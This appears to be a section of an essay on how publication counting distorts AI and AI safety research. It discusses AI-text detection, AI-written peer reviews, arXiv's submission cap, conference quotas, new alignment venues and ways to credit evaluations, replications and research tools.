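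Pangram classifies text by its style, so it can't show whether a person or a model did the research. A researcher who writes poor English may also have good reasons to use a chatbot. Pangram does seem to rarely mislabel human writing as AI-generated. A blog post, *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, relays the company's report that its first known error on a long text from before 2020 was a poem repeating six words four thousand times. The post also cites audits that found no higher error rate for non-native writers.

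Acceptance at the workshop was still somewhat informative. Heavily AI-written papers were much less likely to be accepted, and over 90% of the papers the chairs chose as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written. Counting a candidate's accepted papers is therefore more reliable for a committee than counting everything the candidate has posted online.

That advantage may not last, because reviewers use chatbots too. In 2026 the detector flagged 17% of the workshop's reviews as entirely AI-written. Arditi and colleagues found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one AI-written review and one human-written review, and the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but if the pattern is general, AI-written papers will be accepted more easily as AI-written reviews spread.

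Conferences also have too few reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by language-processing conferences, describes the strain in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). It received 10,518 submissions in January and 17,087 in May, a rise of 62%, while its pool of qualified reviewers grew by 23%. The number of senior reviewers who oversee the process hardly changed, so each had about twelve papers to handle instead of seven. Demand varies between cycles, which may explain some of the jump. The organisers wrote that the problem seemed to be too many properly prepared papers submitted in good faith, rather than junk.

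Good papers can also make publication counts less reliable, because a correct theorem that a model proved in an afternoon is poor evidence of the author's skill. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student, describes using AI to solve an open mathematics problem and then spending three weeks with an adviser making the proof clear, while worrying that someone else would publish first. The three weeks helped readers but brought Harlev no credit. Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to take more care but anyone who does so alone is at a disadvantage. Harlev urges hiring committees to state in job advertisements which kinds of work they will value.

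AI tools also speed up some projects more than others. An agent can run an attack on twenty chatbots overnight, but it can't make a developer release its next three updates sooner. In the earlier example, a paper from a long project had to count more than six times as much as one from a short project to be worth the student's time. If AI triples the number of short projects the student can attempt but not the number of long ones, the threshold rises to 18. Nobody has measured this shift in AI safety, but it gives reason to expect that counting outputs distorts topic choice more in 2026 than it did in the older studies.

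### Limiting how much people submit

arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, physics and mathematics, introduced a cap on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may send two new papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server had received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In October, the first month under the cap, it received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

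Allowing for October's extra day, that is a rise of about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed growth, especially because submissions follow the academic calendar. arXiv also applied the cap to every subject at once. Starting with half of the subjects would have left the other half as a comparison.

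The total number of submissions may be a poor measure of the cap's effect. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If so, the cap could free much of that time with little effect on the total. arXiv also told its users that it was seeing more salami papers. This is an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that the older data, which gave little sign of widespread slicing, may be out of date.

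The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone named on it, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap itself because it ties the pace of science to the hours that volunteer moderators can spare. It does, but without the cap the pace would still depend on the same volunteers, and careful authors would wait in a longer queue.

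Conferences and journals have tried several rule changes. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has set quotas for 2027. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), where single-author papers had increased thirteenfold in a year, also has new rules, according to a comment under Arditi and colleagues' analysis that quotes them.

| Venue | Limit | Whose allowance a paper uses |
|---|---|---|
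| arXiv | Two a month | The submitter's |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 per author, and only one on which no author qualifies as a reviewer | Every author's |
| AISTATS 2027 | 12 per author, or three for someone with no paper at four leading conferences | Every author's |
| TMLR | From two a year for papers written alone to nine a year for papers with nine authors; double for active reviewers | Every author's |

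The last column affects how many papers a laboratory can submit. Under arXiv's rule, a laboratory of nine people who put all nine names on every paper can post 18 papers a month by taking turns to submit. Under TMLR's rule, they can submit nine a year, or 18 if each of them works alone. Adding names under TMLR's rule therefore halves the laboratory's total, but it raises each person's own list from two papers to nine, so people are still tempted to add names wherever a hiring committee gives every co-author full credit.

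ICLR acknowledges that its rule for newcomers gives qualified reviewers a reason to agree to be listed as authors on papers they did not work on, and says it is watching for such deals. The rule addresses a real problem, since about 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author on the programme committee, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers that had one. But the rule may also restrict established researchers from other fields, such as a doctor who wants to study how patients use chatbots, which is a drawback for AI safety because the field already has few studies of people.

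Submission limits can hurt people who never exceeded them. Cao, Li and colleagues show mathematically in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that rejecting papers for breaking a limit can be substantially unfair. A student might lose her only submission because her supervisor's name was on too many others. ICLR set its limit as high as 20 partly to protect junior researchers, who can't always control which papers a supervisor joins. JPART, a public administration journal, limits authors to three submissions a year but stops them after two if its editors reject both without review. This rule penalizes careless submissions without further restricting careful authors.

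None of these limits gives a student much reason to choose a longer project. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors had more than 20 papers in 2026, and someone who reaches the limit at one venue can submit to another. A limit set by the assessor would have more effect. If a hiring committee looked only at each candidate's best three papers, the long project's paper in the example above would need a weight of about five instead of 18. The long project would still be riskier, because half the people who try it end up with nothing to show.

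One rule for limiting submissions directly restricted their topics. SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, stopped taking papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and encourage authors to go elsewhere. The server still accepted some empirical studies of AI in society case by case, but theoretical papers about the future of AI had to find another outlet, regardless of their quality.

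Rules against AI-written text are harder to enforce than caps. In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity specialists liked the idea of the bans but doubted that anyone could enforce them at arXiv's scale.

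### Creating new venues

Researchers can make a neglected kind of work count by starting a venue with its own reviewers, without having to persuade any committee to change its rules. Early in 2026 a group of researchers announced plans for an AI alignment journal. They intend to begin with theory, including agent foundations and formal proofs of safety, because they think conferences serve it badly. The journal will pay its reviewers and credit them by name. The reviewers will write a short guide to be published with each accepted paper, explaining who should read the paper, what it adds and what its limits are. Software will do some of the routine checking, and the founders hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission.

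The reviewers' guide could help assessors and officials who can't judge the mathematics themselves. But the journal's first subject, agent foundations, won't do much for the topics that O'Brien and colleagues' experts most wanted, since they ranked it far below dangerous-capability evaluations. The founders don't plan to publish replications at first, though one of them saw a strong case for doing so later. The founders also admit that the journal could become one more place where people chase status.

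A new track at an established conference has an advantage over a new journal because committees already recognise the conference's name. The AI conference AAAI added a special track on AI alignment for its 2025 meeting, and researchers can list papers from it on their CVs as AAAI papers. The simplest way to game such a track is to relabel an ordinary robustness paper as alignment, so more alignment papers would not by themselves show that anyone had changed topic. Stronger evidence would be contributors who had previously worked on something else, or who used methods that the main track seldom accepts.

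Conference tracks for position papers have become more important to people who write about AI policy. Since late 2025, arXiv has generally accepted computer science position papers and reviews only after they pass peer review elsewhere, although ordinary research on the effects of technology is exempt, according to The Decoder. The chairs of a conference track can now decide whether an argument about regulation appears on arXiv. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position track to be substantially human-written, on the grounds that AI-written text can drift from what its authors meant.

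### Giving credit for useful safety work

An assessor who wanted more decision-relevant research could reward it directly. The difficulty is in measuring it. In the simplest account, the value of a study to a decision-maker is

value = chance that the result changes the decision × gain from the better decision

Suppose a careful evaluation before a model's release has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and fixing that flaw in time would be worth 100 units. The evaluation is then worth 10 units on average, but nine times out of ten the release goes ahead as planned and the evaluator seems to have changed nothing. If evaluators get credit only when they change a decision, most good evaluators will get none, and all of them will be tempted to exaggerate small problems. Giving them credit whenever a company says it used their work lets the company favour those who bring good news.

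Under a better design, the developer or regulator would write down beforehand which results would lead to which choices, and the evaluator would earn credit for a sound answer delivered on time, whatever it was. The doctoral student could then list her study of safeguards on her CV with a letter from the regulator, even if the report stayed confidential. People could game this by choosing decisions that someone has already made, or by setting a threshold that no plausible result would reach. An outsider with access to the files could check a sample of cases, but this costs money and requires the company's cooperation. The REF's case studies lack this protection because universities pick their best stories after the fact.

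Giving credit for replications would help a regulator find out whether a published defence works. But in Kohrt and colleagues' corrected simulation, when publication was guaranteed, the simulated laboratories produced many careless replications. AI agents that can rerun published code overnight make such replications even easier to produce. Assessors could give credit only for replications that test a result under new conditions, and only if a decision-maker relies on that result and it is on a list the researchers don't control.

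Gross and Bergstrom's problem also applies to negative results, because a failed project can look like an idle one. Some journals in other sciences address this with registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. This would suit a test of whether a safeguard still works after several model updates, since either answer is useful. Researchers could still submit dozens of machine-written plans for experiments that are bound to fail, so reviewers would have to consider what each failure would teach and limit how many plans each person can submit.

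A maintained tool, such as software for running evaluations, may save more work than any paper about it. Downloads are the obvious measure of a tool's use, but they are easy to fake because a script can download a package thousands of times. Developers could also split one tool into five to raise their count, as researchers sometimes split one study into several papers. Assessors could instead ask a few named users what they would have done without the tool, although in a small field those users may be friends of the developers who will want the same favour later.

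Each of these designs takes more of an assessor's time than counting does, and none helps a researcher whose contract ends before the work is done. Longer funding is still the best-supported remedy for that problem, based on the HHMI comparison. Funders are well placed to test whether these designs work. A programme as popular as grantmaking.ai could tell a random half of its applicants that replications and maintained tools will count as much as papers. It could then compare what the two halves propose, and check two years later what they had done.
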